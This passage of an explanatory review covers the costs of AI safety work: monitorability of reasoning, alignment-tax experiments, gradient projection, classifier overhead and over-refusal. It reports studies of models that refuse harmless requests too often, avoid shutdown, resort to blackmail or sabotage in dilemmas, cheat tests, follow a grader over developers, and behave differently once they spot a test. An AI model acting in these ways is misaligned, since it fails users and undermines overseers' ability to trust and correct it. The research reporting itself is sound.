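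The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags every case scores 0. In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and answers. The models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned longer.

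To test the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a series of models, using about 100 times as much computing to pretrain the largest as the smallest. It then trained each one further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks. The researchers ran every model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models at points where they were equally capable.

A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a larger model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. A larger model does more internal calculation for each word it writes, so it can work out more without writing it down. The smaller model has to write out more of its work, which can take more computing in total than a short answer from the larger model. OpenAI calls this extra computing the monitorability tax.

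OpenAI also uses the term for a loss of capability. The two meanings are consistent if we count opportunity costs, as these invented figures show.

| Option | Computing | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 | 60 | 0.5 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 3 | 70 | 0.6 |
| Small model, very long reasoning | 3 | 66 | 0.8 |

A developer that switches from the first option to the last pays for two more units of computing and gets a model that is more capable and easier to monitor. For the same money, it could instead have let the large model reason for longer. The small model scores 4 points lower on capability than that alternative and 0.2 points higher on monitorability. OpenAI describes the capability loss it found as small.

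The experiment leaves out waiting time, which would matter to customers who need quick answers. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models did not fit the pattern, so chance may have affected the results. The capability tests were similar to the training tasks, and a small model might fall further behind on unfamiliar work.

Developers may be able to limit the extra computing needed for better monitoring by using it only on answers they find suspicious. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions about their answers, such as whether they had made meaningful use of a hint, and let the monitor read the reasoning that came before each reply. This improved monitoring, especially for models that had originally reasoned only briefly. Showing the monitor only the replies helped less. OpenAI tried only a few kinds of question.

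### Is monitorability a free gift of training?

Some researchers had noticed that reasoning becomes easier to monitor during ordinary training, even when that isn't a goal. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) tested how general this is by studying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, a model attempts tasks with checkable answers, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. The rewards depended only on the answer and its format, so any gain in monitorability was a by-product.

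They trained two small models, with 1.5 billion and 4 billion weights, on different kinds of tasks. The table gives the average gains on part of their test suite, using the same 0-to-1 score that OpenAI used.

| Training tasks | Gain in the first 300 steps | Further change, steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
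| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Despite the paper's title, the gains in monitorability were neither universal nor lasting. Most came early, and their size depended on the training tasks. Training the larger model on science even made it harder to monitor on coding questions. The early gains may also be overstated, because Xiong and colleagues used the highest score from the first 300 steps, and random variation alone would make the highest of several scores look like an improvement.

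Adding instruction-following tasks helped most consistently. After 600 steps on other tasks, another 600 steps on following instructions raised the larger model's best score to 0.64, compared with 0.54 for training without such tasks. This still involves some trade-off, because the developer could have used those steps to teach the model something else. Capability rose in most runs, but training on instructions alone was the exception.

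These findings are compatible with the monitorability tax because Xiong and colleagues followed the same model through training, while OpenAI compared models of different sizes. Training can make a model's reasoning more informative, and a smaller model may still be easier to monitor than a larger one. OpenAI's reinforcement-learning results look similar to those of Xiong and colleagues. In two large training runs, monitorability rose at first and then changed little.

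In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, monitorability and capability rose together on some kinds of task and moved in opposite directions on others, and the pattern differed between the two models. A higher monitorability score also does not mean that a model depends more on what it writes. The gains went along with more predictable responses and closer attention to the question, and in many cases the more monitorable versions paid less attention to their written reasoning when they produced the answer. A monitor may therefore learn more from the text even when the model does more of its reasoning outside it.

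### Reasoning that stays inside the model

OpenAI's explanation for the tax gives a reason to expect it to rise. If larger models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, a smaller model will have to write more and more to match them, and at some point it may not be able to. The developer would then have to give up capability as well as computing power. OpenAI's results are from 2025 models, and it warned that much longer reinforcement learning could also make reasoning less informative.

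OpenAI found that longer reasoning makes a model easier to monitor when it is in use, but Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer reasoning during training could reduce the gains in monitorability, even when it improved performance. In their tests, harder tasks were also consistently more difficult to monitor, and those are the tasks for which developers most want large models.

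## Experiments on what safety training and capability training cost each other

Safety training can lower a model's scores on mathematics and coding tests, and capability training can make a model less safe. To measure the first effect, researchers usually test a model's general abilities, train it to behave more safely, and test it again. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

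score before − score after.

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) uses the same difference but counts every gain as zero. If safety training raises a score from 60 to 63, the tax is −3 by the first definition and 0 by the second. Under the second definition, as with Young's squared cosine, the tax can't be negative, whatever the experimental results.

A before-and-after comparison also leaves out what the model could have gained from other training in the same time. A model that loses no mathematical ability during a week of safety training may still be worse at mathematics than it would have been after a week of mathematics training.

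### Why one kind of training damages another

A language model uses the same weights for everything it does. Training changes them in small steps, each of which makes the model a little better at the current training examples. A step that teaches a model to refuse requests for poison recipes also changes weights that it uses for algebra, and the safety examples contain no algebra that would reveal the damage. Researchers call this loss of earlier skills forgetting. Sun, Zhang and colleagues think it causes part of the alignment tax, along with other problems such as poorly chosen data and models that learn to refuse too much.

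The wording of the examples matters too. Safety examples often come from human writers or another AI model. A model trained on them learns to imitate an unfamiliar way of reasoning along with the refusals, and may then reason that way about mathematics.

Early measurements were mixed. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic with the first study of the tax, in 2021. Askell's team found that light methods, such as a prompt describing a helpful and honest assistant, did not make large models less capable. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported the losses in InstructGPT described earlier and removed most of them by mixing in original training data. The same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that training on human feedback made small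 models worse at many tasks but improved larger ones.

A later study by Lin and colleagues found losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), the best remedy they tried was model merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model. It reduced the losses but did not eliminate them.

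### Safety training on reasoning models

The largest losses come from experiments on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-weight model that other researchers had made by training an ordinary Qwen model on worked solutions. They trained it for five passes over 1,000 safety examples from one of two sets. The first set paired each harmful question with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The second, called SafeChain, contained long reasoning that led to a refusal.

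The table shows the model's average score on three math and science tests, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions to which it gave a harmful answer.

| Model | Reasoning score | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training, then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training, then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

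Training on short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but it left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before its reasoning training. Training on SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the reasoning score by only 7 points. The SafeChain paper had reported that it could improve reasoning on some tests, but Huang and colleagues found a loss on all three of theirs.

Huang and colleagues also tested two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen model. Training on short refusals lowered both models' scores on a set of difficult science questions by about 15 points. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO's score by 8 points, while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The other model, from DeepSeek, lost only 1 point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest that familiar text does less damage, since a related DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain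 examples. However, the DeepSeek model's harmful answers also fell by less than 9 points.

### Training on the model's own words

Xie and colleagues directly tested the idea about familiar text. They had a smaller, 7-billion-weight version of s1.1 rephrase three sets of safety examples, then trained a separate copy of the model on each original set and each rephrased set. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe responses to 38.3% of the prompts in three safety tests.

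| Safety examples | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, rewritten | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short refusals | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With short refusals, rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 points the model had lost, but lowered safety by about 3 points. The improvement with STAR-1 was small. The loss was still between 9 and 16 points after rewriting, so unfamiliar wording explains much of it but not all.

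Xie and colleagues also found that ten safety examples were enough to make the model refuse harmful requests effectively. This suggests that the model could already recognise such requests and mainly had to learn to refuse them. If so, developers may be able to use far fewer safety examples. In the same experiments, adding more safety examples in their original wording lowered reasoning scores further.

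Text that a model wrote earlier can still differ from what it would write now. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, therefore let the model write fresh answers throughout training. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the model that also receives an instruction about safety. At each word, training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The two differ mostly in the first ten or so words and word fragments, where the model begins either to help or to refuse. After that they mostly agree, so training changes little. Ordinary training on fixed examples, by contrast, gives every word equal weight.

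Compared with training on fixed text, the method improved the balance of safety and reasoning by 8.85 points on a model with 1.5 billion weights and by 5.49 points on one with 0.6 billion. Those were the largest gains among five models of up to 8 billion weights.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) confines the changes further by training only the probabilities of the 50 words or word fragments that best distinguish a refusing version of the model from the normal one. The method needs only 100 harmful requests. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average capability score rose from 68.9 to 69.2. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%, and the capability score fell by half a point.

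### Removing the harmful part of a training step

Other researchers leave the safety examples as they are and change the training steps. Suppose a model has only two weights, *a* and *b*. Raising either weight by one unit adds 1 to the model's errors on general tasks, so these errors grow fastest in the direction (1, 1). Raising *a* by one unit improves safety by 3, and raising *b* by one unit reduces it by 1, so safety improves fastest in the direction (3, −1). A step of (3, −1) improves safety by 3 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 10 but also adds 3 − 1 = 2 to the errors on general tasks.

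To protect the general tasks, we remove the part of the step that points along (1, 1). Its size is

(3 × 1 + (−1) × 1) / (1² + 1²) = 1.

Subtracting (1, 1) from (3, −1) leaves (2, −2). This new step changes the general errors by 2 − 2 = 0 and improves safety by 3 × 2 + (−1) × (−2) = 8, so the model gets 80% of the safety gain with no loss on general tasks. The missing 20% equals the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is Young's tax rate.

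This operation is called projection. Sun, Zhang and colleagues apply it to several general abilities at once and regularly recalculate the directions. *SAVeR²*, by Sun, Liu and colleagues, applies it only when safety and general ability conflict. Suppose the best step for safety were (1, −3), which would also reduce general errors by 2. *SAVeR²* would leave this step unchanged. Sun, Zhang and colleagues' rule would change it to (2, −2), which has no effect on general errors, so the reduction would be lost.

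The arithmetic is exact only for very small steps, because the directions change as the weights move. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the remaining damage stays below a limit that depends on the squares of the step sizes. The limit for ten steps of one tenth the size would therefore be about a tenth of the limit for one full step.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the signals inside the network instead. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. They run 1,000 general examples through the model, record the inputs to each layer as a matrix *K*, and allow only changes Δ for which Δ*K* = 0. Then

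(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*,

so the layer treats those examples exactly as before. In practice few directions are completely unused, so they also allow changes in directions that the examples hardly use.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of harmful answers in one safety test fell from 13.8% to 0.5%, while scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding stayed almost the same. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also became safer, but its score for following instructions fell from 96.2% to 93.2%. The projection made each training step take 5% to 8% longer.

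When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general ability but became less safe. Each additional ability the method protects rules out some directions in which safety training could change the weights. In the two-weight example, protecting a second ability that declined in a different direction from (1, 1) would rule out every safety step.

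Li, An and colleagues retested this method on four models and got much weaker results. Harmful answers fell from 2.9% to 1.2% on one model and did not fall on the other three, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They were comparing the method with their own and may not have found the best settings for it. Even so, a developer couldn't count on the original results carrying over.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that projection increased the average gain from two rounds of safety training. The gain rose from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 19.7% to 33.0% on a Llama model. The average covers tests of safety, truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so the increase is evidence of a better overall result, but it doesn't show how much came from preserving ability and how much from adding safety.

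*SAVeR²* covers the widest range of sizes. It combines projection with detailed scoring of the model's reasoning and extra training on mathematics and coding.

| Weights | Safety before | Safety after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 31.0 | 82.7 | 45.9 | 47.4 |
| 7 billion | 44.0 | 92.8 | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| 14 billion | 65.8 | 94.3 | 73.4 | 73.8 |

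Sun, Liu and colleagues also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. Its score for safe reasoning rose from 38 to 73, and its score on a general knowledge test fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

They describe the tax as effectively eliminated, but the averages hide some losses. The 7-billion model's score on one of the two coding tests fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The model also became more likely to refuse harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. It refused about 5% of such requests before the training and 48% afterwards, or 22% if the training included harmless examples. Mathematics tests don't measure this change.

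### Teaching good behaviour earlier and more broadly

Projection limits the damage from safety training done after a model has learned its other skills. Developers can also include examples of good behaviour in the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied the portrayal of AI in the training text. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

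A model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text reduced this to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the text, reduced it to 9%. In scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents, the rate still fell from 40% to 6%. The difference remained after both models received identical safety and instruction training. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model trained with the added documents.

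The average score on seven capability tests fell from 49% to 45%. Some tests showed no loss, but the score for everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. The average was 47% when the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining, and most of the safety benefit remained. That version needed only a tenth as many documents, and developers could apply it to a model they already have. Tice and colleagues trained each version only once, so chance may account for some of these differences.

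How broadly safety training generalizes matters because nobody can train a model on every situation it will meet. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers at Anthropic tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. The model initially misbehaved 22% of the time. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well, which reduced the rate only to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to 3%, and using nearly three times as many of these examples reduced it to about 1%.

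They then tried training on conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma. These are quite different from the test, where the AI itself has to act, but 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of them achieved the same result as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The model trained on advice also did better in a separate, broader check for misbehaviour. The result depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

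Using 28 times less data reduces what Leike calls the development tax and leaves more of the training budget for other skills. Training on copies of a test can produce an excellent safety score without making the model much safer elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have that training.

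In a related experiment, Anthropic trained each model on documents about one of two sets of values, then trained all the models on the same examples of preferences about cheese. Each model then expressed preferences in other subjects, such as art and transportation, that fitted the values in its documents. What a model learns from an example of good behaviour therefore seems to depend on the explanation it has already learned.

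### When capability training weakens safety

Huang and colleagues also found that each of the three reasoning models they tested was less safe than the model it came from. Reasoning training raised the Qwen model's reasoning score by 23 points and its rate of harmful answers by 44 percentage points. The reasoning models that scored higher on science questions gave harmful answers more often.

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models with 3 billion to 235 billion weights. Distillation, which trains a model on text written by a stronger model, generally made models less safe when the text was reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. In the worst case, the success rate of one type of attack on a Llama model rose from 7.9% before distillation to 58.6% afterwards.

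However, the three safest models in the comparison were all reasoning models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen3-Next. Reasoning gave many models a chance to recover after an attack had pushed them towards a harmful answer. Without an attack, models often scored as less safe when they reasoned. Li, Zhen and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the final answer contained harmful material. On one test, four models that can switch reasoning on or off gave unsafe responses 9.3% of the time with it off and 16.3% with it on. With reasoning on, the final answers alone were unsafe 10.8% of the time, so most of the increase came from the written reasoning.

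Model size had no consistent effect on safety. Larger models were safer in the Gemma family but less safe in several others. Recent Qwen, GLM and Mistral models were both safer and more capable than their predecessors. The companies also differ in how much safety training they do, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of capability training. It does show that a model can become more capable without becoming less safe if its developer works on both.

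Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, studied what models learn from reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores their work. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

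To distinguish them, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both were then given a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. If the grader's preferences didn't influence a model, learning that the grader rewards finishing the task should not make it more dishonest.

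The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Capability training had made the model's honesty depend much more on the grader. It had not simply made the model dishonest, since the late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that honesty would earn a reward. The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding tests, though its strength varied between tests. The invented preferences in these tests concerned harmless matters such as the style of quotation marks.

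Højmark and colleagues found a similar difference in a version of an open OpenAI model that others had trained to cheat on tests for a higher score. It shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Training that rewards cheating on some tasks may therefore also affect a model's behaviour on others.

These results seem to conflict with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who report that the benefits of their safety training lasted through later reinforcement learning and that behaviour kept improving. A likely reason is that Anthropic's training includes tasks that reward harmless behaviour, while OpenAI had left safety training out of the run that Højmark and colleagues studied. The two teams also measured different things, and a model could behave better in fictional dilemmas while becoming more sensitive to what a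 grader rewards.

### Could the tax be negative?

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), staff at AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, argue that researchers should look for more methods like training on human feedback, their main example. Alignment researchers developed this training to make AI systems follow people's intentions, and it also made language models more useful.

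Bai's larger models support this argument, but the newer results on safety training mostly don't. In *SAVeR²*, average ability rose slightly at two of the three smaller sizes, but those models' safety training also included mathematics and coding problems. When Sun, Liu and colleagues removed those problems from the 7-billion-parameter model's training, its mathematics score fell by 2.5 points and its coding score by 3.6. A fair test would compare the safer model with one whose extra training consisted entirely of such problems, and that second model might well have gained more.

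*SafeSteer* avoids this difficulty because it uses no general training data. Average ability rose by 0.3 points on one of its four models and fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points on the others. Tice and colleagues found losses of 2 to 4 points. There is therefore good evidence that careful training can teach a model to refuse harmful requests while reducing its ability by a few points or less, but only weak evidence that such training can improve ability. This is unsurprising, since a refusal protects other people but doesn't help the person asking get what they wanted.

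A negative tax is more likely where the unsafe behaviour also makes the product worse. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a version of o3 added irrelevant code that no customer would want, because a hidden grading file checked for it. Training that stopped this behaviour would make the model both safer and more useful, as AE Studio predicts. But on a benchmark with a similarly flawed grader, the improved model would lose points, and researchers would record a positive tax.

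### What small models and test scores leave open

Most of the capability losses above come from models with at most 32 billion weights. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger, but it dates from January 2025, and the main comparison includes only one general test of it. The experiments on o3 and Claude involve leading companies' models, but their main results concern behaviour rather than lost ability. The percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to losses in frontier models. Bai's results suggest that larger models lose less, and Fu and colleagues report the greatest gains on small models, perhaps because those stood to lose more. But larger models might have more skills for safety training to disturb.

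Frontier developers also train differently. Huang and colleagues finished the reasoning training first and then trained only on refusals, a sequence they describe as simplified. A developer that mixes safety and capability examples throughout training may lose much less than the 7 to 31 points they measured.

The scores are rough. AIME 2024, one of the mathematics tests that Huang and colleagues used, has only 30 questions, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. It also cites a study of 60 popular benchmarks, 29 of which had become poor at distinguishing the best models. On such a test, two frontier models could score nearly the same even if safety training had made one noticeably weaker at harder work.

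Results also depend on how researchers run a test. Niu and colleagues report a score of 74.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a well-known collection of mathematics problems. On 500 questions from the same collection, Li, An and colleagues report 24.8% for the same model, and Xie and colleagues report 19.2%. The choice of questions is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 50 points, which is larger than the average loss of reasoning ability in any of these experiments. Scores from before and after training are therefore comparable only within a single study.

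Most of these experiments measure safety by how often a model refuses harmful requests, as judged by another AI model. One request that Huang and colleagues treat as harmful asks for a Spanish swear word. A model that learns to refuse such requests gets a better safety score, but the score is little evidence of whether the model would sabotage its developer's work. Capable models can also recognise tests. Højmark and colleagues describe a case in which GPT-5.5 noticed that a task was comparing the grader's wishes with the user's, and sided with the user because it took the task for a test. Safety training that mainly taught a model to spot tests could produce a high safety score and a low safety tax without making the model any safer in use.

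## What released models show about reliability and the cost of safeguards

Evidence about the most capable models comes mainly from outside researchers who test released models and from system cards, the documents in which developers report their own safety tests.

### Has reliability risen with capability?

A model that carries out a long task has to be far more reliable than one that answers a single question. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single failure ruins the task, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per step, it is about 90%. These figures assume that failures are independent and that the model never recovers from one. If a model with a 99% success rate per step could repair half of its mistakes, it would fail at only 0.5% of steps and finish the task about 61% of the time.

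In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that larger language models with more training in following instructions had become less reliable in one respect. When they couldn't answer a question, they tended to give a plausible wrong answer, whereas earlier models often avoided the question. The newer models still failed on some easy questions, so there was no level of difficulty below which users could safely trust them.

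Those models are now long out of date. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5. The models worked as agents on 165 general tasks from the GAIA benchmark, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. Each agent did every task five times. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its work.

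Over those two years, overall reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely on the general tasks. The separate measures of reliability changed very differently.

| Quality | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Getting the same result every time | Little improvement |
| Coping with broken tools and changed formats | Most models already score near the maximum |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest improvement |
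| Stated confidence that matches the success rate | Clear improvement |
| More confidence in successes than in failures | Better in customer service, flat or worse on general tasks |
| Keeping to rules, such as checking a customer's identity | Clear improvement |

An agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding in all five. A developer who reports the best of five attempts can therefore make an unreliable agent look almost perfect.

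However, agents can fail less often than they used to while their reliability score stays flat, because Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of accuracy. By their formula, an agent that always fails at a task scores 1 for consistency and a successor that succeeds half the time scores 0, though any user would prefer the successor. Some of the inconsistency of capable models may come from tasks they have only partly mastered. Rabanser and colleagues suggest another cause, that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs. They found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

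Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks, including wrong answer keys, so an agent that was confident and right could look overconfident. When Rabanser and colleagues left out the faulty tasks, most agents' predictability improved. They also used only one software setup per benchmark, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

People lose time checking and redoing an unreliable agent's work. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 tasks right, checking a result takes 5 minutes, and redoing a failed task takes 30. Someone who checks everything spends 500 minutes checking and 300 redoing failed tasks. If the agent flagged 20 doubtful results that included all 10 failures, checking only those would take 100 minutes, and the total would fall from 800 minutes to 400. This saving depends on the agent's ability to distinguish its successes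 from its failures, which has not improved on the general tasks.

### False answers and refusals to guess

A developer can reduce a model's false answers by increasing its knowledge or by training it to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. OpenAI's 2025 summary of its hallucination research gives an example of training a model to answer "I don't know", using a set of short factual questions called SimpleQA.

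| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The newer model's accuracy was 2 points lower, but it made about a third as many errors. When it answered, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for the older model. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would still rank the older model first, as Kalai and colleagues would predict.

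OpenAI's flagship models have also improved. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On conversations in which users had reported factual mistakes, Astra made substantially fewer errors. In another test, where the search tool needed for the task wasn't working, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra. The second result is clearly about honesty. The first could come from greater knowledge, more caution or both, because OpenAI counted the responses that contained an error, and a model can avoid errors by declining to answer.

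### What classifiers cost

Many developers run classifiers alongside their main model. These are separate AI systems that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. They use extra computing power and sometimes block harmless requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a safeguard system developed by Anthropic increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is also its alignment tax on Leike's measure. The system raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic limited the extra computing by building the classifiers from a smaller model.

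Even if a model rarely refuses, most of its refusals can be mistakes, because dangerous requests are rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were dangerous, a rise of 0.38 percentage points in the refusal rate would add 38 refusals per 10,000 conversations, of which at most one would be justified.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a design that needs less computing. A simple probe, which looks for warning signs in the model's internal signals, screens every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go to a second stage, which includes a classifier that needs more computing than the probe. In an invented example, if the probe adds 1% to computing, the second stage adds 24%, and 5% of exchanges reach it, the average increase is 1 + 0.05 × 24 = 2.2%. Of the four systems that Anthropic compared, the production version with this design was the most robust and needed the least computing, and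 Anthropic considered its refusal rate acceptable.

The drawbacks of safeguards increase further when they have to cover more subjects. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for selected organisations. When Fable's classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were too broad and would catch some harmless requests, but preferred this to a later release.

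The 5% figure is an average, and the burden is very uneven. A novelist may never trigger the classifiers, while a biologist would get the weaker model for most of her professional questions. The figure also isn't directly comparable with the 0.38 points from 2025, because the new classifiers cover more subjects and users who trigger them still get an answer.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. If they are, better classifiers made the model more useful without making it less safe.

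Safeguards sometimes block fewer requests partly because the model is less capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that the classifiers on Opus 5 trigger 85% less often than Fable's, so customers get fewer refusals. One reason is that the classifiers now allow people to analyse source code. Another is that Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, which made it weaker at them and left less dangerous ability to guard against.

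Anthropic made a similar choice with Mythos 5.2, giving up some capability in a narrow area for safety. During training, it limited the model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model ended up roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related skills such as coding were unaffected.

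### Other running costs

Some safeguards reduce privacy. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it said it would keep all traffic on models of that class for 30 days so that it could look for attacks spread over many requests. Companies that want a service that stores nothing have to give that up under such a rule. Anthropic no longer applies it to everyone. Help Net Security reports that, for version 5.2, Anthropic is testing a feature that monitors data stored on the customer's own systems, and that eligible customers can use the models with no data retention even before they adopt the feature. The 30-day rule still applies to other customers.

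OpenAI monitors GPT-6 Astra for misbehaviour whenever the model uses tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that this has a "significant compute cost" but gives no figure.

OpenAI also instructs its agents to interrupt the user for permission before certain actions, such as purchases. In simulated office work, this instruction reduced the rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for the newer Astra. It therefore prevented about 11 unintended outcomes per 100 tasks with Sol and fewer than one with Astra. A fixed safeguard becomes less worthwhile as the model improves, unless the outcomes it still prevents are especially serious.

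### From refusals to partial answers

Developers also train models to refuse requests without any classifier. Traditional refusal training teaches a model either to help fully or to refuse, depending on whether the request seems harmful. This works badly for questions that both a safety officer and a poisoner might ask.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI shifted the focus of this training from the user's request to the model's answer. The training rewards helpful answers, including those that suggest a safer alternative, and penalizes unsafe content more heavily the more severe it is. The model can then give general information while leaving out details that someone could act on.

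Suppose 95% of the people who ask a certain question about toxic chemicals mean no harm. A full answer is worth 10 points to each of them but does 200 points of damage when given to anyone else. With a partial answer, the benefit is 7 points and the damage is 10.

| Response | Average value |
|---|---|
| Full answer | 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 200 = −0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 |
| Partial answer | 0.95 × 7 − 0.05 × 10 = 6.15 |

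If the model can only answer in full or refuse, it should refuse, and 95% of the people asking get nothing. The partial answer is much better than either, but each harmless user still loses 3 points compared with a full answer.

OpenAI found that GPT-5, which had this training, was safer than o3 on such ambiguous questions, made less severe mistakes, and was substantially more helpful. GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways, but OpenAI also found these benefits in controlled experiments, so the training method probably caused much of the improvement.

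### Newer models that are more capable and better behaved

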